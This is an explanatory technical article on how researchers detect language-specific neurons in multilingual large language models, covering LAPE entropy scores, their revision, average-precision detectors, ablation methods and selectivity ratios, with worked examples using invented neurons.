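# Metrics for detecting language-specific neurons in large language models

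## What it means to call a neuron language-specific

A multilingual large language model processes and generates text in many languages with one shared set of parameters. Researchers find individual neurons in these models whose behaviour differs sharply between languages, and they call them language-specific neurons. One such neuron might take high values on almost every word of a French newspaper and stay near zero on the English translation. The methods for finding these neurons, known as detectors, measure different quantities in the model and do not all use the same definition of "language-specific".

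### The feed-forward block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token's vector separately. Most detectors look for neurons in the feed-forward block. In its plain form the block computes

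FFN(x) = f(x W₁) W₂

where x is the token's vector of length d, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned parameters, and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The vector f(x W₁) is the block's hidden layer, and it is usually longer than x, often with 4d coordinates. Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation. If kⱼ is column j of W₁ and vⱼ is row j of W₂, the same formula becomes a sum over neurons:

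aⱼ = f(x · kⱼ),  FFN(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

A neuron compares the input with a fixed pattern kⱼ and adds a fixed vector vⱼ to the output, scaled by the neuron's activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the patterns as keys and the output vectors as the values stored under them.

Llama-type models use a gated form, one of several variants that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed:

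FFN(x) = (f(x W_gate) ⊗ x W_up) W_down

The sign ⊗ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Each neuron now has two values, a gate activation aⱼ = f(x W_gate)ⱼ and a linear factor uⱼ = (x W_up)ⱼ, and contributes to the output through their product zⱼ = aⱼuⱼ. The function f is usually SiLU, f(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which keeps the sign of its input and never falls below about −0.28. The gated block has three matrices instead of two, so the original design shrinks the hidden layer to two thirds of its width to keep the parameter count the same. Even so, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

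Papers differ in which units they count as neurons. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,359,872 neurons for the 7-billion-parameter model. That is almost four times the number of hidden-layer units, so the count must include units outside the hidden layer. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix, including the attention matrices.

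Papers also define "activated" differently. Tang and colleagues call a neuron activated when its gate activation exceeds zero. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), a neuron is activated if removing it changes the resulting embedding by more than a set amount. A neuron with a gate activation of −0.2 and a large linear factor would be inactive by the first definition but could easily be activated by the second.

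### Four choices in every detector

A detector has four parts: the signal it reads from each neuron, the score it computes from that signal, the cut-off it uses to flag neurons, and the rule it uses to assign flagged neurons to languages.

The detector in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) illustrates these parts. The paper compares English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three models. Its signal is the average absolute size of the value that enters the last matrix of the block (zⱼ in the gated form). Its score is the neuron's average on one kind of text divided by the sum of its averages on all four, so a neuron with no preference scores 0.25 on each. For the cut-off, the paper first sets aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, whose removal harms performance on every kind of text. It then ranks the remaining neurons by how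 far their score exceeds 0.25 and keeps the top 2% of the network. The assignment rule allows one neuron to enter two sets, because each kind of text has its own ranking.

These parts can change independently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) keeps Kojima and colleagues' signal but replaces their score, average precision, with a correlation ratio, which gives one number for both positive and negative associations. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) changed the signal instead in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Earlier work counted how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero. They replaced zero with a high percentile of the neuron's activations, arguing that negative activations can also carry information.

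A relative cut-off such as "the top 2%" always returns a set of neurons, even if the model has no language-specific ones. Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to academic subjects (biomedicine, humanities and so on) instead of languages. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject, yet the ranking still produced a full set of "biomedical" neurons to remove. An absolute threshold can show that no neurons qualify, but someone has to choose its value, and a value that suits one model may not suit another.

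Assignment rules differ in how they treat neurons that several languages share. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) counts the languages in which a selected neuron's activation probability (the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero) passes a threshold. A neuron that passes in only one language is language-specific, and one that passes in several but not all is "language-related". The paper treats neurons with high probabilities in every language as general. Other detectors would put a language-related neuron into two or more languages' sets and still call it language-specific.

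### Preference, exclusivity and necessity

Behind the differences in method lie three claims that one might make about a neuron and French. The neuron may respond more to French than to other languages (preference). It may respond only to French (exclusivity). Or the model may need it in order to process French, and not need it, or need it much less, for other languages (necessity). Exclusivity implies preference, but neither implies necessity, and necessity implies neither of them. Four invented neurons show how the claims come apart:

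| Neuron | Active on French tokens | Active on Spanish and English tokens | Rise in French loss if removed | Rise in Spanish and English loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Neuron A activates more often on French than on other languages, but not only on French. Neuron B activates only on French, but the model performs just as well without it, perhaps because another neuron carries the same information. Neuron C activates equally often in every language, but removing it affects only French, which could happen if later layers use its output only in French contexts. Removing neuron D hurts performance in every language, so D is not language-specific in any sense. A detector that counts activations would flag A and B but miss C.

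Real models contain neurons of these kinds. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes (classifiers that may read only a few neurons) to search for neurons that fire "if (and ideally only if)" a feature is present. They found neurons that are active almost exclusively on French text, apart from French names and other words tied to France. In a model with 70 million parameters, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing a single neuron raised it by only 0.2%, so that neuron is close to B. Real models also contain neurons like D. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) disabled the neurons that were active in all ten languages they studied, and performance on downstream tasks fell by up to 91.6%.

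The dissociation also holds for whole populations of neurons. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment on academic subjects, a simple linear classifier identified the subject of a question from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. But removing the neurons most associated with a subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Activations can clearly contain information about a category even when there is no group of neurons that only that category depends on.

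Published definitions often mix the three claims. Tang and colleagues describe language-specific neurons as those with a higher activation probability for one or two languages, which is preference. They also conclude that a model's proficiency in a language is mainly due to a small subset of neurons, which is a claim of necessity that they support with a separate removal experiment. Kojima and colleagues describe neurons that fire "uniquely for each language", which sounds like exclusivity, but their score is high for any neuron whose average activation ranks target-language texts above the rest, even if the neuron is active on all of them. They also include the neurons that rank those texts lowest, so their version of preference covers responding less as well as responding more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces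 the detector DLN, uses a still broader definition, in which a neuron qualifies if its activation values for some languages are distributed differently from its values for the others.

Exclusivity can be defined strictly or loosely. Wang and colleagues feed a model translations of the same text and call a neuron specific if its activation on the last token is above zero in one language and at or below zero in every other. Zhang and colleagues also require that a specific neuron be activated for only one language, but they count it as activated if its activation probability for that language exceeds a threshold. Tang and colleagues report a threshold of 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2. With that threshold, a neuron active on 55% of French tokens and 50% of Spanish tokens would count as activated for French alone.

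*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines language specificity by necessity, on the principle that "Activation does not imply functional necessity". A set of neurons is specific to a language if disabling it harms that language disproportionately. Necessity matters most for explaining what a model does, but it is the hardest property to attribute to a single neuron. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both does damage. Necessity is therefore primarily a property of sets of neurons, while preference and exclusivity can be measured one neuron at a time.

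### Measuring damage

Testing necessity requires a measure of how well a model handles a language, usually prediction loss, also called negative log-likelihood. The model assigns a probability p to each token of a text given the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of −ln p over those tokens, measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

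Some studies report damage as a rise in perplexity and others as a rise in loss, and converting between the two requires the starting value. A rise in perplexity from 5 to 6 is a rise in loss of 0.18 nats, while a rise from 20 to 21 is only 0.05. Armstrong and colleagues compare their own damage of 1.82 to 3.37 nats with the "sub-unit perplexity changes" of Tang and colleagues. The effects in Armstrong and colleagues' study may well be larger, but the difference in units means the figures can't be compared directly to determine by how much.

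Researchers disable a neuron in two main ways. Zero-ablation sets its activation to zero, which deletes the term aⱼvⱼ from the block's output. In a gated block, zeroing the gate activation has the same effect as zeroing the product. Mean-patching replaces the activation with its average over the other languages, which for a French neuron means its average on non-French text.

The choice between zero-ablation and mean-patching can determine the result. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.1 on French text and 0.9 on other languages. On French text, zero-ablation removes the neuron's whole contribution, including the large part that all languages share, whereas mean-patching lowers its average activation by only 0.2. If another neuron averages 0 on English and 0.7 elsewhere, zero-ablation barely changes its activation on English text, while mean-patching raises the average by 0.7.

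There are general reasons to doubt that zero is a neutral value for a neuron's activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) cites earlier work that called the zero point arbitrary, and favours averages because they remove only the information that varies across the reference texts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeroing usually pushes a network outside the range of activations it had in training. Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a language neuron to zero does not really switch it off, because replacing activations with their 10th percentile hurt question answering more. Their results support this only in part. For neurons chosen with their percentile signal, the 10th percentile lowered exact-match scores more than zero did in all six combinations of model and language. For neurons chosen with LAPE, the entropy-based detector of Tang and colleagues,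 zero did more harm in three of the six combinations and the same harm in one.

On-target damage is the rise in loss on the neuron set's own language after an intervention, and off-target damage is the rise on the other languages. Studies often show both in a square grid with a row for each disabled set and a column for each tested language, so that on-target damage lies on the diagonal. The selectivity ratio condenses the grid into one number. For sets that each belong to a single language, the DLN study computes it as

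selectivity = (sum over languages of on-target damage) / (sum over languages of mean off-target damage)

A selectivity ratio should be reported with the two damages used to calculate it, because the same ratio can describe large or negligible effects. If disabling each language's set of neurons does 0.30 nats of damage to that language and an average of 0.003 nats to the others, the ratio is 100. The ratio is also 100 if the damages are 0.003 and 0.00003, although such sets would hardly matter to the model. The ratio also becomes unstable as off-target damage nears zero. Armstrong and colleagues, who first subtract the damage done by disabling an equal number of random neurons, report ratios that start at 37 to 1. That lowest figure matches a model with average on-target damage of 2.19 nats and average off-target damage of −0.060, if the minus sign is dropped. The negative value means that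 the other languages suffered less damage than they did from random removals.

For comparing sets of neurons, the standard measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones, and it is stricter than the percentage of one set that also appears in the other. Kojima and colleagues found that the French and Chinese sets in a small model, with 2,000 neurons each, had 93 in common. That is 4.7% of either set but a Jaccard overlap of 0.024. Zhao and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, so their overlap of French with English can differ from that of English with French.

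### The main detectors

Six detectors recur in the literature. PLND is Zhao and colleagues' method, and CRANE is Le and Li's, named after their paper. The cut-offs are each study's defaults.

| Detector | Signal | Score | Usual cut-off | Meaning measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, Tang and colleagues | Share of tokens with activation above zero | Entropy across languages (low is specific) | Lowest 1%, plus a minimum activation probability | Preference |
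| Average precision, Kojima and colleagues | Mean activation per text | Area under the precision-recall curve | Top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 per language | Preference, in either direction |
| Sparse probe, Gurnee and colleagues | Mean activation per text | F1 score (balance of precision and recall) of a classifier on k neurons | Best k neurons, often k = 1 | Preference; close to exclusivity if precision is high |
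| PLND, Zhao and colleagues | Layer output with and without the neuron | Size of the difference | Fixed threshold, passed on every document in the language | Necessity, within one layer and with no comparison between languages |
| CRANE, Le and Li | Neuron's estimated contribution to the model's output | Kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of that contribution across texts | Fixed threshold on kurtosis normalised within each layer | Necessity, estimated first and then tested by zero-ablation |
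| DLN | Full distribution of activations per language | Overlap between the distributions | Lowest 1% of overlaps | Preference, in the broad sense of any difference |

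## Entropy of activation probabilities: LAPE

Tang and colleagues introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) in 2024 to detect language-specific neurons, and it is still a common starting point and baseline for work on them. It measures how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language, and then how strongly those frequencies concentrate in a few languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used LAPE to look for neurons specific to programming languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applied it to both neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features.

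### The algorithm

Tang and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 and BLOOM models on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens per language. They left Japanese out for BLOOM, which had no Japanese in its training data. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each neuron and each language k, measure the activation probability pₖ, the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
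2. Divide each probability by the sum over all languages, which gives shares qₖ that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares.
4. Discard every neuron whose activation probability does not exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, pooled over neurons and languages. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it is 0.515.
5. From the remaining neurons, keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model.
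6. Assign each of these neurons to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold from step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 in symbols are

qₖ = pₖ / Σₘ pₘ,  LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The entropy is 0 if a neuron activates in only one language. It reaches its maximum, ln l for l languages, if the neuron activates equally often in all of them. For seven languages the maximum is 1.95 nats.

Tang and colleagues mention the 1% cut before the activity filter, but their numbers are consistent with filtering first, as described here. They found about 23,000 neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, which is a full 1% of its 2.29 million. Filtering after the cut would probably have left fewer. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) explicitly states that it filters first and then takes the lowest 1% to 5% of scores.

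Step 6 allows a neuron to belong to several languages' sets. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low. In the largest LLaMA-2, the seven sets have 34,527 members in total, so each selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 sets on average. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* apparently assigns each neuron to only one language instead. Its seven LAPE sets for Llama-3.1-8B add up to 4,587 neurons, which is 1% of the neurons in that model.

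### A worked example

This example uses five invented neurons and three languages to show how the score behaves. The maximum entropy for three languages is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The last column applies the LLaMA-2 threshold of 0.515.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy (nats) | Passes the activity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Q | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.51 | No |
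| R | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 | Yes |
| S | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| T | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Yes |

Neuron P's probabilities add up to 0.70, so its shares are 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. The French share contributes 0.13 nats to the entropy and the other two contribute 0.19 each, for a total of 0.51. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of languages, which is easier to interpret. This number is 1.7 for P, 2.2 for T and almost exactly 3 for R.

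Neuron Q's activation probabilities are those of P divided by 100. Normalisation removes any common factor, so the two neurons have the same entropy, although Q is active on only six French tokens in a thousand. Without a filter, the lowest 1% by entropy could fill up with neurons that rarely activate. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies the threshold on the grounds that some uniformly inactive neurons "achieve low entropy trivially".

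The filter also removes nontrivial neurons. Neuron S activates on 40% of French tokens and never on other languages, like the exclusive neuron B in the previous section. Its entropy is the lowest possible, but LAPE discards it because its activation probability of 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.515. A neuron must activate on more than half of a language's tokens to qualify, so LAPE favours neurons that respond to nearly any text in the language over neurons for a particular French word or verb ending. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* reports similar thresholds of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, both measured on programming languages.

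LAPE uses the same threshold for all layers, although neurons in some layers are active much more often than in others. The DLN study found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the average neuron's activation is above zero on 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% in the least active middle layer and 48% in the last layer. Neurons near the two ends of the network are therefore more likely to pass a threshold above 50%. Tang and colleagues found most of their language-specific neurons in the bottom and top layers. If LLaMA-2 has a similar activity profile, the threshold may partly explain that pattern.

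### The original experiments

The first evidence for LAPE was a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Tang and colleagues selected neurons or parameters with several methods, set them to zero and measured the change in perplexity. They tested on one million tokens per language of Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which was too recent to be in either model's training data but came from the same source as the text used for detection.

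The simplest alternative to LAPE selected neurons with an activation probability above 95%. This rule does not compare languages, so it also selects neurons that are active on almost every token of every language. Such rules tend to produce large sets of neurons that overlap across languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports this result for a baseline that selects neurons whose activation is above zero throughout every sentence in a language.

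The closest competing method kept the entropy but computed it from mean activation values instead of activation probabilities. Disabling the neurons it selected for one language also harmed others. For example, disabling the Indonesian neurons worsened the model's Spanish. In models that use SiLU, mean activations can also be negative, and entropy is not defined for negative proportions.

The third method compared with LAPE used parameter changes instead of activations. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instruction examples in each language and recorded how much each parameter changed. They then selected the parameters that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others. Zeroing these parameters produced no clear language-specific pattern, and neither did zeroing randomly chosen neurons.

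Disabling the neurons that LAPE identified for a language mostly harmed that language. The pattern also appeared in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models and in a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, where disabling either language's neurons harmed both languages. The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 25%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters shared by the two writing systems.

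Tang and colleagues also concluded from the perplexity results that neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language, but their own neuron counts do not support this. The layer-by-layer counts for the 7-billion-parameter model, which include a neuron once for each language it is assigned to, add up to 5,024. That is about 1.4 languages per neuron if the sets together cover 1% of the model's neurons. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter model is slightly higher, at 1.5. Less damage to other languages in a larger model could also mean that the model copes better with losing shared neurons.

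A second experiment tested the quality of generated text. The researchers translated open-ended questions into six languages, collected answers from the largest LLaMA-2 model, and had GPT-4 rate them from 1 to 10. The last column below gives the lowest rating when a different language's neurons were disabled.

| Language of the question | No neurons disabled | Own neurons disabled | Lowest rating with another language's neurons disabled |
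|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Every language's rating fell most when its own neurons were disabled. With the Chinese neurons disabled, the model answered one question written in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English phrases. However, the effects on ratings were less selective than those on perplexity, where Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible. Disabling a language's own neurons lowered its rating by 1.39 points on average, and disabling another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. For French questions, disabling the Spanish neurons lowered the rating almost as much as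 disabling the French ones. The table has no row for randomly chosen neurons, so it can't show how much of the 0.63 points would result from disabling any set of neurons of that size.

Tang and colleagues also ran the opposite intervention, raising the neurons' activations to their average for the language. LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. This shows that LAPE neurons can influence the output language, but a neuron can do so without being necessary for processing that language.

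### Why the English set is so small

In the largest LLaMA-2 model, LAPE assigned 836 neurons to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer English-specific neurons because English dominates its training data. English makes up 89.7% of that data, and none of the other six languages exceeds 0.16%.

Their counts for BLOOM are consistent with a link to the training data. English makes up 33.7% of BLOOM's data, and its neuron count is much less of an outlier there. It has 445 neurons, against 551 for Vietnamese and 653 for Chinese. Indonesian, with only 1.4% of the data, has 2,823. But Vietnamese makes up only 3.0%, so the amount of training data does not explain the counts by itself.

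The pattern persists in newer models. The DLN study found 61 English neurons among the 4,587 that LAPE selected in Llama-3.1-8B. It found 45 in SmolLM3-3B and 90 in Qwen3-4B. These few English neurons are not especially important. Disabling the 61 in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on English by just 0.004 nats, with either zero-ablation or mean-patching, while zero-ablating each other language's set raised the loss on that language by between 0.07 nats (Spanish) and 1.72 nats (Japanese).

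Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that English uses many neurons but shares them with almost every other language, because the model uses English as a pivot. These neurons have high activation probabilities across languages and therefore high entropy, so LAPE treats them as general. English may also differ from other languages mainly in the negative range of activations, which LAPE does not examine. DLN, the detector based on overlap between distributions, provides evidence for this.

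These explanations are compatible, and the counts alone cannot separate them. Under the last two, the small number comes from the score and would be little evidence of how many neurons the model uses for English. The claim that English "requires fewer neurons" needs evidence from a detector without the same restrictions.

### What the score cannot detect

LAPE counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is positive, so its score does not reflect some differences between languages, such as differences in activation magnitude. Suppose a neuron's activation is always positive, averaging 0.5 on English and 3.0 on French. The neuron clearly separates the two languages, and it contributes six times as much to the block's output on French if the linear factor is the same. But its activation probability is 1 in both languages, so its entropy is at the maximum.

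LAPE also ignores differences between negative activations. With SiLU, a neuron might stay near −0.05 on Spanish and −0.25 on Japanese. Both languages get an activation probability of 0, so the activity filter discards the neuron. How much these losses matter in practice depends on the choice of signal, and a later section compares the alternatives.

LAPE is also unlikely to find neurons that are mostly silent in one language but active in the others, because their entropy is high. With seven languages, the maximum entropy is 1.95 nats. A neuron with an activation probability of 0.60 in one language and 0.05 in the other six has an entropy of only 1.23 nats. If the two probabilities are swapped, the neuron's activity still distinguishes one language from the rest, but its entropy is 1.84 nats, close to the maximum. Kojima and colleagues deliberately include such neurons in their average-precision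 method.

Finally, the score does not reliably distinguish neurons specific to one language from neurons specific to two. With seven languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of French and 60% of Spanish tokens and never on the others has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A neuron nearly exclusive to French, active on 60% of French tokens and 1.75% of tokens in each of the other six languages, also scores 0.69.

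The formula also does not account for similarity between languages. The first neuron would have the same score if it responded to French and Japanese instead of French and Spanish. Step 6 of the algorithm records which languages pass the threshold, but only after entropy has been used to select the neurons. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative to the languages compared and has no meaning for a single language.

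### The revised score

Zhang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, revised LAPE to deal with neurons that several languages share. They argue that a neuron has two relevant properties. One is its specificity, which they measure with the same entropy as before. The other is its "effectiveness", or how much the neuron takes part when the model works on a task, for which they use its highest activation probability in any language. The new score combines the two:

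score = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ − λ maxₖ pₖ

As in LAPE, the method selects the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores. The second term lowers the scores of neurons that are very active in at least one language, and the coefficient λ controls by how much. This term serves the same purpose as LAPE's activity filter, but it adjusts scores gradually instead of applying a fixed threshold.

The invented neurons from the worked example show the effect. With λ = 0.34, their scores change as follows:

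| Neuron | Activation probabilities | Entropy | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| T | 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Q | 0.006, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| R | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.78 |

Entropy alone ranks the almost inactive neuron Q equal to P and well above T, which is very active in two languages. The revised score ranks T above Q and still ranks neuron R, which is active in every language, last.

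If λ is too large, neurons like R begin to be selected. Zhang and colleagues therefore set λ automatically to exclude neurons active in all languages. The DLN study repeated this procedure and obtained λ values of 0.297 for SmolLM3-3B, 0.341 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.441 for Qwen3-4B. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' study used the same formula but worked quite differently, with λ fixed at 0.04 and the lowest 5% of scores selected. An activation probability cannot exceed 1, so the second term can lower a score by at most λ. At 0.04, it has little effect except on the order of neurons with nearly equal entropy, since the maximum entropy for the study's ten languages is 2.30 nats.

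The second part of the revision is the assignment rule from the previous section, which sorts the selected neurons into language-specific, language-related and general ones by the number of languages in which they pass a threshold τ. Like Tang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues set τ at the top 5% of all activation probabilities. With τ at 0.515, P would be specific to French, T would be related to French and Spanish, and R would be general. The languages that share a language-related neuron need not be related to each other, so a neuron shared by Japanese and Swahili gets the same label as T.

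Zhang and colleagues tested the categories on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for mathematics. They identified the neurons from responses to MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages, and then measured accuracy on MGSM with those neurons disabled. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the text was in the right language.

Disabling only the language-specific neurons had little effect on most languages. Thai accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and Bengali by 9, but no other language lost more than 6 points on its own set. Disabling the language-related neurons as well caused much larger losses of 53 points in Japanese, 52 in Thai, 42 in Russian, 38 in Chinese and 36 in Bengali, though English, Swahili and Spanish still lost no more than 4. Also disabling the general neurons reduced accuracy by at least 12 points in every language,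 whichever language's neurons the researchers had chosen.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that shared neurons contribute substantially to a language's performance. The results support this but overstate the contrast between specific and related neurons. In this model, a language other than English has on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones, so the second intervention disabled about four times as many neurons as the first. The comparison doesn't include sets of equal size, so it can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of size.

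They also report that disabling one language's related neurons has no significant impact on other languages. This is roughly true of the European languages tested, but not of several Asian ones. Disabling both the specific and related Bengali neurons reduced accuracy by 36 points in Bengali, 40 in Thai and 32 in Japanese. Thai's relative loss was somewhat smaller than Bengali's because it started from a higher accuracy, but the damage to Thai and Japanese makes it hard to describe these neurons as a Bengali set.

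Separating the categories makes the language-specific sets cleaner. In the DLN study's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the revised method labelled 1,814 neurons as language-specific, against 4,587 for LAPE, and the selectivity ratio on Wikipedia text rose from 22.8 to 126. The smaller sets also did less damage to their own languages. The loss on Chinese increased by 0.10 nats, compared with 0.33 for LAPE's set. Part of the effect that LAPE attributed to Chinese-specific neurons came from neurons that Chinese shares with other languages, mainly Japanese.

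## Average precision of a single neuron

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. Kojima and colleagues instead use the activation's value and treat each neuron as a language classifier. If ranking texts by a neuron's average activation places French texts above texts in other languages, the neuron counts as specific to French. Average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the neuron ranks the texts.

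### From word senses to languages

The method comes from research on concepts. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) defined "expert units" as neurons that can classify a concept with a given average precision (AP). Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, used the same score to control what GPT-2 writes about. Their concepts included separate senses of one word, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race. For each concept, they ranked all neurons by AP on 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. During generation, they fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average value on sentences with the concept. In GPT-2 Large, fixing 60 to 80 of the 414,720 units analysed brought birds into a story, while fixing 200 made the model just repeat the word "bird".

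They also tested whether the AP ranking matters by fixing 30 neurons at a time, starting from the top. For the concept "man", fixing the top 30 neurons caused the largest increase in the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that". The effect mostly declined further down the ranking, but neurons 121 to 150 were an exception, so a neuron's AP is only a rough guide to its effect on the output.

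Kojima and colleagues adapted this method to languages with four changes:

| | Suau and colleagues | Kojima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A concept | A language |
| Value for each text | Highest activation on any token | Average activation over all tokens |
| Neurons kept | Highest AP | Highest AP and lowest AP |
| Value fixed during generation | Mean on texts with the concept | Median on texts in the language |

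The method averages each neuron's activations over tokens to find neurons that respond throughout a text. It also keeps the neurons with the lowest AP, because a neuron whose activation is reliably low on French text also carries information about French.

The detection procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), half from a paraphrase dataset and half from a translation dataset.
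2. Run the model on all 3,000 texts and average each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text.
3. Choose a target language, label its 500 texts 1 and the other 2,500 texts 0, and compute each neuron's AP.
4. Sort the neurons by AP and keep the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000.

The procedure then repeats steps 3 and 4 with each of the other languages as the target. It excludes the word embeddings and the output layer, which are language-specific by design because they represent particular words and characters.

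### A worked example

To compute AP, sort the texts by the neuron's average activation, from highest to lowest. If there are P texts in the target language and the k-th of them has rank rₖ, then

AP = (1/P) Σₖ k / rₖ

The fraction k/rₖ is the precision at that point in the ranking, meaning the share of texts so far that are in the target language. Here is an invented neuron's ranking of six texts, two of them French:

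| Rank | Text | Average activation | Label | Precision at each French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French A | 0.9 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Spanish | 0.7 | 0 | |
| 3 | French B | 0.6 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | English | 0.4 | 0 | |
| 5 | German | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 6 | Japanese | −0.1 | 0 | |

The AP is the average of 1.00 and 0.67, or 0.83. If the Spanish text dropped below French B, the AP would be 1.

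AP depends only on how the neuron's average activation ranks the texts. It can therefore detect neurons that LAPE misses, such as one whose activation is positive on every token but much higher on French. However, a high AP does not imply a large difference in activation between languages. A neuron that averages 0.51 on every French text and 0.50 on every other text has a perfect AP, although its contribution to the model's output hardly changes between languages.

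### An uneven scale

AP runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect detector of the language scores 1. With 500 target texts among 3,000, a neuron that ranks texts at random has an AP of about 0.17, not 0.5, because about one text in six is in the target language at any point in the ranking.

A neuron that separates the target language perfectly, but in the negative direction, ranks all 500 target texts below the other 2,500. Precision is 1/2,501 at the first target text and rises to 500/3,000 at the last, so the neuron's average precision is about 0.09 rather than 0.

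AP can therefore rise 0.83 above chance for neurons that respond more to the language, but fall only 0.08 below it for neurons that respond less. No single cutoff distance from chance works for both groups. For example, accepting every neuron at least 0.1 away from 0.17 would admit many weak positive detectors and exclude every negative one. Kojima and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a fixed number of neurons from each end. Computing AP a second time with the sign of the activation reversed would also solve it, because a perfectly inverted detector would then score 1.

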